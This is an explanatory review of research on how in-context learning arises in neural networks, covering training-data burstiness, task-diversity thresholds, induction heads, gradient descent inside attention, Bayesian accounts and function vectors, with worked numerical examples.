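A sequence of eight labelled drawings is very different from a web page. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives a general argument that provides part of the answer. If earlier tokens carry information about later ones, a model that predicts well must become more certain as it reads further, whatever its design. Earlier tosses of a single coin with a known bias carry no information about later ones, so there is nothing to learn in context. If each sequence comes from one of several unknown sources, early tokens help to identify the source, as in the Bayesian account of training on many tasks. However, the argument covers only sequences like those in training, and a list of questions and answers in a prompt is not much like ordinary prose.

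Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for something in prose that could serve the same purpose as those examples. They call it a parallel structure: two phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. In one passage, "mortality rates again in 2015" precedes "Infant mortality in 2013". The wording differs, but the first phrase makes it easier to guess that the second will end with a year.

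To find such pairs automatically, they took a small language model, GPT-2, and trained it for one step of gradient descent on earlier phrases. They then measured how much the step had improved its prediction of the last token in a later phrase:

strength = log P(last token, after the step) − log P(last token, before the step)

A large improvement suggests that the two phrases are examples of the same "task". In the pairs with the largest improvements, the researchers replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They then continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on the altered text and tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

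In-context accuracy, measured as the margin over guessing, fell by 51.1 percent on average, compared with 1.5 percent when the same number of randomly chosen tokens were replaced. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, which changes the weights, both groups of models scored about the same, so the drop was not simply a loss of ability at the tasks. Exact repetition doesn't account for the whole drop, because accuracy still fell by 37.9 percent when the researchers left repeated phrases alone and damaged only the other parallel structures. The models also became much worse at copying their input, even though the text still contained all its repetitions.

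This is the best evidence that Chan's explanation extends to real text, but the models could already learn in context, and the damaged text taught them that patterns often break off in a random word. Chen and colleagues deliberately made existing models unlearn the ability because training new ones from scratch was too expensive. The result is therefore stronger evidence that such text can weaken in-context learning than that parallel structures create it. Larger models also lost a smaller share of their ability. The smallest fell from 17.3 points above guessing to 5.1, and the largest, with 1.6 billion parameters, fell from 38.7 to 24.0.

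Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models from scratch and tracked induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Whether these heads formed depended largely on how often pairs of neighboring tokens recurred within a sequence and how reliably the first token of a pair predicted the second. In one series of experiments, they selected natural text so that a smaller share of the sequences contained repeated pairs. The heads became weaker, and at a share of 30 percent they did not form. Differences in how unequal the token frequencies were mattered only in borderline cases. Repetition therefore seems to be the more basic requirement, at least for induction heads, but copying after a match is only part of what a model does with the examples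 in a prompt.

How developers join documents into training sequences can also affect burstiness. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) found that methods producing burstier sequences often gave better in-context accuracy. But one method did significantly better than another with the same measured burstiness, so this measure doesn't fully explain the differences in performance.

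### Training on data without words

If the statistics matter more than the meaning, data with no meaning should also teach a model to use its context. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change in steps, each cell according to the states of its neighbors. Each sequence followed a new rule, set by a small neural network with random weights, and a transformer had to predict how the grid would continue. The transformer couldn't have memorized the rule, so it had to work the rule out from the steps already shown. In the grids, as in text, a few patterns were very common and most were rare.

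After training transformers on 164 million tokens of automata data, the researchers trained them on ordinary text, mathematics or code. In most comparisons, their perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, ended about 4 to 6 percent lower than that of models that had skipped the first stage. The automata data also worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of text. When the researchers reset parts of the network between the two stages, resetting attention hurt performance most, which suggests that the useful part of the first stage was learning to look things up in the context. After that stage, the models had 22 times as many attention heads that match repeated tokens as untrained models.

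Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments and got a similar gain of 5.4 percent. They then changed the size of the random numbers used to initialize the token embeddings. This alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0 percent and eliminated the advantage of the automata. In further experiments, with the starting weights chosen to suit each method, training on automata first still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text to learn from, but not when it had a billion.

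Stern and colleagues also found that models began to forget the automata as soon as training on text started. Mixing automata into every batch prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve results on text. Plausibly, text already teaches most of what the automata teach, so a head start helps only where text is very scarce. Both studies mainly measured how well models predict text, which is indirect evidence about learning from examples in a prompt. They do show that a transformer can learn to infer a new rule from its context without training on any text. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) extends the approach to music and protein sequences.

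### Does it take a transformer?

Chan and colleagues also ran their experiment with two recurrent networks, a simple one and an LSTM, matched to the transformer in depth and approximate size. They tried 30 combinations of settings for each, half with 2 layers and half with 12. None did better than chance on the in-context test. The recurrent networks were also no better than the transformer at memorizing, so a stronger preference for memorizing doesn't explain why they failed the in-context test. Chan and colleagues concluded that in-context learning needs both the right data and the right architecture.

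Recurrent networks can still learn in context. Younger and colleagues trained an LSTM to do so in 2001, on tasks it could solve only that way. Chan's result concerns a harder case, in which memorizing also works.

*Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) compared thirteen architectures in both situations. When every sequence posed a new problem, all thirteen learned in context on the easiest versions of three tasks, though transformers and several newer designs did best on the hardest. The researchers then reran Chan's experiment. On average the recurrent networks failed again, but in their best runs the simple recurrent network, the LSTM and the related GRU all succeeded when at least 90 percent of sequences were bursty. A convolutional network was the only architecture that never succeeded.

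Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick attribute the recurrent networks' success to lucky settings. Their result may therefore differ from Chan's partly because the groups tried different numbers of settings. RetNet, another alternative to the transformer, succeeded in only 2 of 108 runs. At that rate, a set of 30 runs would include no successes more than half the time.

Other comparisons also suggest that recurrent networks and transformers differ only in degree. On the in-context task in *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), LSTMs and GRUs performed about as well as a standard transformer, while the simple recurrent network fell behind once the context held 17 or more examples. One likely reason for such gaps is that a recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. *xLSTM 7B*, a recurrent language model from 2025, averaged 20 percent accuracy on tests with 131,000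 tokens of context, although its developers had trained it on contexts of at most 32,000.

The example furthest from a transformer is a simulated mixture of chemicals. *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention* (Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture in which a list of context items and a query set the speeds of the reactions. The mixture settled into stable concentrations, from which a simple readout identified the context item that matched the query. Training adjusted how the inputs affected the reactions, and afterward the system reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on classes that were not in its training data.

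Unlike attention, these reactions can't compare the query with each item separately. Each reaction responds to the whole input at once. Inputs in which the first item matches the query occupy one region of the space of possible inputs, those in which the second item matches occupy another, and training tunes the reactions to tell the regions apart. This needs enough adjustable reactions. With two chemicals and two context items, accuracy stayed near 50 percent, but adding a third chemical solved the problem. For longer contexts, the mixture needed roughly as many chemicals as there were items. The task was also easier than Chan's, because the query always had a match in the context and the system only had to point to it.

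The chemical system depended on its training data in a familiar way. When the researchers trained it on few examples from a few classes with little variation, it memorized those classes, doing well on new examples of them but poorly on new classes. Adding more classes did not help while the number of training examples stayed small.

Chan's claim about architecture is therefore too strong. Attention makes in-context learning much easier to acquire, especially when memorizing is also possible, but systems without attention can acquire it too. Chan's claim about data has held up better. When Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick removed all bursty sequences from training, none of the thirteen architectures, including transformers, learned in context.

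## How many different tasks must training contain?

The transformers in Chan and colleagues' experiments could handle any bursty sequence by copying the label of a matching drawing. Most learning is harder, because no single example contains the answer. A network trained on a collection of harder tasks can succeed in three ways. It can memorize every task and need no examples. It can do task identification, using the examples only to work out which training task it faces. Or it can learn the task from the examples, which also works for tasks that were never in training.

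Memorizing tasks and identifying them both become harder as tasks are added, as storing labels did in Chan's experiments, but applying a general method of learning does not. Training on enough tasks might therefore produce the general method, and several groups have tried to find out how many are enough.

### From memorizing to learning

Kirsch and colleagues needed thousands of tasks, so they manufactured them from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, a program drew a random matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the ten labels, and applied them to every image x and its label y:

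new image = A x, new label = ρ(y)

Multiplying by A replaces each pixel with a random mixture of all the original pixels. The result looks like noise to a person, but similar images remain fairly similar after the same mixing, so examples still help. Each sequence contained 100 images from one task, and a transformer predicted each label from the images and labels before it.

The researchers compared the transformer's accuracy on the first and last images of a sequence. After training on few tasks, it did well on familiar tasks from the first image and did not improve. It had memorized them, which was presumably possible because each matrix leaves its own traces in an image. After training on more tasks, its accuracy rose during the sequence, but only on tasks from training, a sign that it was identifying the task. With still more training tasks, its accuracy also rose on new tasks, including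 some made from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. This last phase required at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks.

For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained simpler networks that were given one image at a time and no examples. These networks always failed on new tasks, and the number of tasks they could fit grew in proportion to their size. The number of tasks a large enough transformer could fit was not limited in this way.

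The change from identifying tasks to learning them was abrupt within individual networks. Near the boundary, the researchers trained a small transformer 32 times for each number of tasks, and the final training losses fell into two clusters with almost nothing in between. The networks in one cluster had memorized, and their loss rose with the number of tasks. The other cluster had a lower loss and contained the networks that had found the general method. It appeared at about 6,000 tasks, and with still more tasks every run ended in it. On Fashion-MNIST the transition was much smoother, so the abruptness depends partly on the data.

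Adding tasks also lengthened the plateau before the loss fell, while larger batches shortened it. In one run with 65,536 tasks, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Within a limit of 50,000 steps, networks learned the general method only if they had enough tasks but not too many. Keeping the labels in a fixed order for part of each batch removed the plateau, which suggests that having something easy to memorize early on helps a network start learning.

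Kirsch and colleagues also compared several architectures and found that performance depended mainly on how much memory the network had, meaning how many numbers it used to carry information from earlier examples to later predictions. Architectures with equal memory did about equally well, even when their parameter counts were very different. This makes sense because everything the network learns about a new task has to fit in its memory, which grows with every example in a transformer but not in an LSTM.

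### Transfer to other images

Kirsch and colleagues also trained networks only on MNIST tasks and tested them on tasks made from other collections. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, CIFAR10 contains small color photographs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after 99 examples. Guessing would score about 10 percent.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
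|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 |
| Gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |

VSML, an earlier design, builds in more structure by making many small LSTMs share weights. It outperformed the plain transformer on every collection, though only slightly on some.

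The transformer clearly learned something that was not specific to digits. It beat gradient descent by 11 points on clothing and 15 on Japanese characters, and on clothing it did as well as a transformer trained on clothing tasks. On the photographs, both methods were close to guessing. But gradient descent went through the examples only once here, making one update after each, so the table doesn't show that the transformer beats gradient descent as people normally use it, with many passes through the examples.

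The tests also had the same form as the training tasks, with ten classes, 100 images and mixed pixels, so they show transfer to new kinds of image but not to new kinds of problem.

Mixing the pixels destroys a photograph's spatial layout, which is a large part of what makes it recognizable. In another experiment, the researchers first passed the images through a network already trained on photographs and mixed its outputs instead of the pixels. A transformer trained only on MNIST tasks then reached about 45 percent accuracy on CIFAR10 with 100 examples. In Chollet's terms, much of its earlier shortfall came from lacking a prior about photographs rather than from lacking a better way to learn from examples.

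### Two ideal predictors

Nobody can calculate the best possible predictions for tasks made from images. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which they could. In linear regression, the target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

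A task is a list of eight coefficients, w. Before training, the researchers drew M such lists from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each training sequence used one of these M tasks and contained up to 16 examples, with new inputs every time and noise with a variance of 0.25. The researchers then tested the transformer on new lists from the same distribution.

They compared it with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor is Bayes-optimal if the M training tasks are the only possible ones. It averages their coefficients, giving each task a share that depends on how well it fits the examples:

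share of task i ∝ exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Despite its name, this predictor does use the context, but only for task identification.

Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal if the coefficients can be any numbers from the normal distribution. With a single input, its estimate of the coefficient is:

w = (sum of x × y) ÷ (sum of x² + σ²)

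The σ² in the denominator pulls the estimate toward zero, and this matters less as examples accumulate.

Suppose there is one input, and training contained only two tasks, with coefficients +1 and −1. The new task has a coefficient of 0.5, and its first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. The coefficient +1 misses this target by 0.5, and −1 misses it by 1.5. Their shares are proportional to exp(−0.25 ÷ 0.5), or 0.607, and exp(−2.25 ÷ 0.5), or 0.011, so +1 gets about 98 percent. The memorizing predictor therefore estimates the new task's coefficient as 0.96, while ridge regression estimates it as 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 0.40.

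The table also shows the estimates after four such examples, and the estimates for a training task whose examples are all x = 1, y = 1.

| | Memorizing predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| New task (0.5), one example | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| New task (0.5), four examples | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Training task (1), one example | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Training task (1), four examples | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The memorizing predictor learns a familiar task almost completely from one example. On the new task, more examples increase its confidence in the wrong answer, as happened with the learner limited to 0.9 and 0.1 coins. Ridge regression learns the familiar task more slowly but approaches the right answer on both tasks.

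More training tasks would help the memorizing predictor, because one of them would probably be close to the new task. With training coefficients of −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, the predictor estimates 0.49 after one example and 0.42 after four, and would approach 0.4 with more examples. Four tasks cover one dimension at this spacing, but covering eight dimensions would take 4⁸, or 65,536, tasks.

### The threshold in linear regression

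With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformer performed like the memorizing predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to outperform the memorizing predictor on new tasks and moved toward ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorizing predictor still did poorly.

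The researchers then kept the tasks the same and gave the transformer two or four times as many sequences. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved it closer to the memorizing predictor, as one would expect from more practice on the same tasks. It also moved further from ridge regression and so got worse at new tasks. With 32,768 tasks or more, the extra data moved it closer to ridge regression. The direction changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, at a point Raventós and colleagues call the task-diversity threshold. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

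The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks, whether the number of tasks is above or below the threshold. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression has therefore not minimized its training loss, and this is why it solves new tasks. This doesn't contradict the Bayesian argument about trained networks, which holds only if training finds the ideal predictor.

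Imprecise memory of the training tasks does not fully explain the transformer's performance. The researchers blurred the memorizing predictor by replacing each memorized task with a small cloud of similar ones, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

The threshold also depended on the network. Weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made predictions less accurate. A smaller transformer, with four layers instead of eight, had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making this smaller transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the eight-layer one had no effect. These results suggest that a network with less room to store tasks stops memorizing at a smaller number of training tasks. Kirsch and colleagues, however, found that transformers below a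 certain size did not learn the general method. Both findings can be true if a network needs a certain size to carry out the general method and can use any further capacity for memorizing.

### Where the threshold lies

Raventós and colleagues also varied the number of inputs. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 inputs, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, or about 2,000 tasks per input. It grew more slowly than the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space, which rises exponentially with the number of inputs.

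Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a much lower threshold for a simplified form of attention. With long contexts and plenty of training data, the gap between performance on new and familiar tasks disappears once there are more tasks than inputs. With 8 inputs, that would mean just over 8 tasks. Five tasks have coefficients that vary in at most five independent directions, so the network never has to learn about the others. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that this transition also occurs when the training tasks favor some directions, whichever tasks the test uses.

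The two thresholds differ so much partly because the simplified network cannot represent the memorizing predictor. It needs only enough tasks to get the general method right, whereas an ordinary transformer can also memorize. Lu and colleagues did see a transition near the same point in ordinary transformers, but they trained these on at most 64,000 different sequences, which may have been too few for precise memorizing. Raventós's main model trained on 128 million or more.

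In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two thresholds in a single network. They trained a small transformer on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next item depend only on the current one. The transformer could memorize the training chains and identify which one it was reading, or it could count what had followed earlier appearances of the current item. The second method works for any chain.

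With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized them without first developing the counting method. Gibson and colleagues explain this threshold as a race between counting and memorizing. The counting method took about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing took longer with more chains. When they slowed the development of the counting method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose about tenfold. In 64 runs with 94 chains, the networks either developed the counting method early or had not developed it by the end of training. A similar race might explain the two clusters in Kirsch's experiment.

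The other threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to reflect the network's capacity. Between the two thresholds, the network learned to count but later switched to memorizing (a later section discusses why). Above 7,000, it apparently could not store the chains well enough to benefit from memorizing. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long the switch took with fewer chains, and another method gave about 5,000. Raventós's threshold resembles this one because it also separates networks that return to memorizing from those that do not.

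Researchers disagree about whether any number of tasks permanently prevents memorizing. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller model four times longer, and its threshold did not move. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers to predict balls drawn from urns with different mixtures of colors. Even with many urns, the networks kept drifting slowly toward memorizing. The time this took grew faster than the number of urns, so a very slow drift could look like a permanent threshold in a training run of limited length. The urn task is simpler than regression, so the experiment doesn't refute Raventós's result, but it makes it less certain that the threshold is permanent.

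If the total amount of data is fixed, adding tasks also leaves less data for each. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the effect of more tasks from the effect of less data per task. When a group of less common tasks shared a fixed tenth of the data, the network stopped retrieving stored tasks once the group was large enough. The network kept retrieving them at every number of tasks tested, up to 256, when each task's share of the data stayed the same.

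However, data per task can't fully explain Raventós's result. Increasing the data from about 7,800 to 15,600 sequences per task moved the transformer away from ridge regression when there were 16,384 tasks, but toward it when there were 32,768.

### Is the number of tasks what matters?

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the number of tasks matters only indirectly. They analyzed kernel regression, an older method that combines fixed features of the input and is simple enough to study mathematically. As it receives more data, it learns the simplest parts of the memorizing predictor first. It begins by predicting from the average training task. Next it learns an estimate close to ridge regression, which responds to the examples in a simple way. Much later, it learns the complicated corrections that pull the estimate toward particular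 training tasks.

The example with coefficients of +1 and −1 shows how this can happen. After one example with x = 1, the memorizing predictor's estimate rises steeply from near −1 to near +1 as y passes through zero. The straight line that best fits the same two tasks is w = y ÷ 1.25, which is the ridge estimate. A learner that had so far learned only this line would estimate 0.40 for the new task, although it had trained on just two tasks. The line matches the ridge estimate because the two coefficients have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, like the normal distribution that ridge regression assumes.

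Turnbull and Simon used the same idea to choose four tasks for a problem with three inputs. The tasks averaged to zero and varied equally in every direction, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with fixed features, trained on these four tasks, learned to solve new ones almost perfectly and had not started to memorize the original four after a billion training sequences.

They also tested ordinary transformers, with 256 tasks and the same 8 inputs, 16 examples and noise as in Raventós's experiments. All the sets of tasks had the same mean and variance but differed in kurtosis, a statistic that reflects how often extreme values occur. With randomly drawn tasks, the transformer approached ridge regression and then began to memorize. When the researchers brought the tasks' kurtosis closer to that of a normal distribution, memorizing began later, and when they matched it, memorizing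 did not begin during the experiment. On this account, a large random sample of tasks helps because its statistics resemble those of the whole distribution, and a small, well-chosen set can have the same effect. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), discussed in a later section, shows that how widely the tasks are spread also matters.

The mathematical analysis covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear even how to divide ordinary text into tasks, so we can't use any of these thresholds to determine how varied a language model's training data needs to be.

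## What does the trained network compute when it learns from context?

Raventós and colleagues' transformer made nearly the same predictions as ridge regression once it had been trained on enough tasks. That doesn't show how it computed them, because different calculations can give the same answers. The main proposals are that a network finds an earlier match for the current input and copies what followed it, fits a small model to the examples by gradient descent, identifies which task from training the examples belong to, or compresses the examples into a representation that later layers use.

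### Finding a match and copying

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads, which look up information separately. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. Suppose a novel mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the lookup takes two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds a record that "Mrs" came before.
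2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for positions with a record of "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and raises the probability of that word.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by comparing each model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats, a unit of loss. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

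Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss fell fast enough to leave a visible bump in its curve. Models with only one layer, which can't carry out both steps, showed neither change. The deeper models also became better at predicting repeated phrases in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs" when "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

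Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause, such as a new ability to combine layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could compare the current token with the one before each position, which makes the first step unnecessary. One-layer models then learned in context, and deeper models did so earlier in training than before. They also switched off individual heads in small trained models and found that induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning in models made only of attention layers.

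They did not run this last test on their large models, where the evidence was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) partly fills this gap. Switching off the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences, and severely impaired a model with 3 billion. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

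Induction heads are best suited to predicting repetitive sequences, though, and a smaller loss late in a text is not the same as learning a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads also match tokens that are alike but not identical, which would let them handle more abstract patterns. This is plausible but harder to establish than literal copying.

### Why the circuit forms suddenly

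Gautam Reddy's *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023) connects this sudden change to the features of data that Chan and colleagues studied. Reddy trained a small attention-only network on a simplified version of their task. Burstiness, the number of classes and unequal class frequencies had much the same effects as in Chan's experiments. In-context learning appeared when an induction head abruptly formed. A model of the head with two adjustable parameters reproduced these effects. Reddy attributes the suddenness to a chain of operations that the network learns in order, each making the next easier to learn.

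Gibson and colleagues worked out a similar explanation for their Markov chains. In their simplified transformer, the change is driven by how strongly the first layer attends to the previous item and how strongly the second layer's attention depends on matches. To a first approximation, increasing either one does not reduce the loss while the other is zero, so gradient descent would not increase either when both are zero.

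A more exact calculation shows that weak regularities in the data increase both quantities. For example, an item is slightly more likely than usual to return two steps later, so attending to the previous item slightly reduces the loss. Both quantities grow slowly until attention becomes selective, and then the loss drops sharply. When the researchers removed this regularity from the data, attention to the previous item grew more slowly at first, as their theory predicted. The sudden drop therefore comes at the end of a gradual process that barely affects the loss. Bratulić and colleagues gave a similar explanation for results with photographs.

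The theory also predicts that longer sequences delay the change. In the simplest version of training, the delay is proportional to N ÷ log N for sequences of length N, so increasing the length from 256 items to 1,024 would make the delay about 3.2 times as long. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that induction heads form more slowly when contexts are longer.

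### Gradient descent inside attention

A network can't solve a regression problem by copying if the answer appears in none of the examples. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one attention layer can instead make the same prediction as a step of gradient descent.

Suppose the target is a weighted sum of two inputs. The examples are (1, 0) with value 2 and (0, 1) with value 3, and the query is (1, 1). Gradient descent starts with both coefficients at zero and tries to reduce half the sum of the squared errors. With a step size of 1, it gives:

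new coefficients = 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3)

prediction = 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5

An attention layer can get the same answer without ever calculating the coefficients. It compares the query with each example's input by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results, which is called a dot product. It then uses each dot product to weight that example's value:

prediction = Σᵢ yᵢ × (xᵢ · query) = 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5

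The two methods always give the same output for a first step from zero, because they add up the same terms in a different order. The match requires linear attention, which leaves out the usual rescaling that makes the weights add up to 1. With the rescaling, each example would get a weight of 0.5 and the output would be 2.5.

One step gives the exact answer here only because the example inputs don't overlap. If the second example were (1, 1) with value 5, which fits the same coefficients, one step would give coefficients of (7, 5) and a prediction of 12 for the query. Repeating smaller steps would bring the prediction to 5, and a network with stacked layers can do this.

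Such a construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples. Its weights closely matched the constructed ones, apart from a difference in scale. When the inputs were larger than in training, the errors of both the layer and gradient descent grew quickly, because the step size found in training was now too large.

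Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behavior was much closer to a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs to partly correct for their overlap. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error to reach the solution in fewer steps.

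Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with several standard methods on problems with eight inputs. The best match depended on the network's depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to ordinary least squares, which is ideal for noise-free data. When the researchers added noise, a large network's predictions matched ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal setting.

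They also looked for intermediate results inside a trained network. A small auxiliary network could recover the sum of each input times its target, which is (2, 3) in the example above, from about the seventh layer, and the estimated coefficients from about the twelfth. This order is consistent with the network calculating the coefficients from the sum, but gradient descent and direct methods both need that sum, so the order doesn't show which method the network used.

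All this evidence comes from small networks trained on regression. Von Oswald and colleagues' closest match to gradient descent also depended on using linear attention and giving the layer each input already joined to its target. When they put inputs and targets in separate positions, as in text, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer seemed to be used for joining each input to its target, much as the first step of an induction circuit joins neighboring tokens. The researchers expect gradient descent to explain only part of what happens in larger models.

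### Inferring a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the text that language models train on. A biography might move from a name to a nationality and then an occupation, so a model that recognizes a biography can better predict what comes next. Suppose a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". The examples suggest the relation between names and nationalities, and GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish". On this account, the examples raise the probability of a "concept" that the model already has, rather than teaching it the relation, as in the Bayesian account of training on many tasks.

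A prompt jumps between examples in a way that ordinary documents usually don't. A biography, for instance, doesn't usually jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. These jumps could mislead the model, but Xie and colleagues proved that in-context predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the right concept than the jump can take away. Suppose each example is three times as likely under the right concept as under a wrong one, and each jump counts against the right concept by a factor of at most two. Every example then raises the odds of the right concept by a factor of at least 1.5, and ten examples raise them by a factor of more than 57. Longer examples also help, because they contain more ordinary text for every jump.

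The experiments testing this used artificial documents, each generated from one of five concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs learned in context, and the LSTMs did better. Networks failed if training contained only one concept or if the transitions between tokens were random. They also failed on prompts from new concepts. The theory assumes that the prompt's concept appeared in training, so it explains task identification but gives no reason to expect networks to do more.

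Whether large language models are Bayesian is disputed. A Bayesian predictor's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next observation. For example, the ideal learner for coins that land heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1 starts with a forecast of 0.5. After one toss, its forecast is equally likely to be 0.82 or 0.18, which average 0.5. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes research that found violations of this rule in language models on data whose order should not matter, and other work that considers in-context learning consistent with Bayesian inference.

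*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 noisy points from randomly generated functions and asked for the value at a new point. The models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression, a Bayesian method that was given the correct assumptions about how smooth the functions were, and were well below the errors expected from copying the value of the nearest point. This is good evidence that language models can do more with numbers than look up a stored answer or copy the closest example.

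Akata and colleagues also tried to infer the models' prior from their predictions. The predictions seemed to fit rough functions better than smooth ones, but this was partly due to the measure, which also made predictions from a Gaussian process that assumed smooth functions look rough. Further training on smooth functions shifted the models' apparent prior toward them, as expected if the prior comes from the outer loop.

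### Function vectors

If a model infers a task from examples, it should hold some record of what it inferred. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports such a record. The researchers gave models prompts with examples of a simple task, such as producing the opposite of a word, and recorded each attention head's average output at the end of the prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted one head's average output at a time. For some heads, this restored much of the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they added together the average outputs of the ten most effective heads and called the sum, a single list of numbers, a function vector.

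They then gave GPT-J a new word with no examples and added a function vector partway through the network. Average accuracy on six tasks, including translation and naming capital cities, rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures count only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector added, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent without it.

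Adding the vector near the end of the network had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in later layers and doesn't contain the answers itself. Todd and colleagues compare it to a reference that a program uses to call a function. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) applies their method to the meaning of negated sentences. It also describes closely related "task vectors", which other researchers found at about the same time as Todd and colleagues did their work.

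Strong evidence from real language models shows that function vectors affect behavior. However, the models could have learned most of the tested tasks in training. Nobody can work out a country's capital from the capitals of other countries, so the examples in the prompt must be causing the model to retrieve something it learned earlier. The experiments don't show that a function vector could represent a task that was absent from training.

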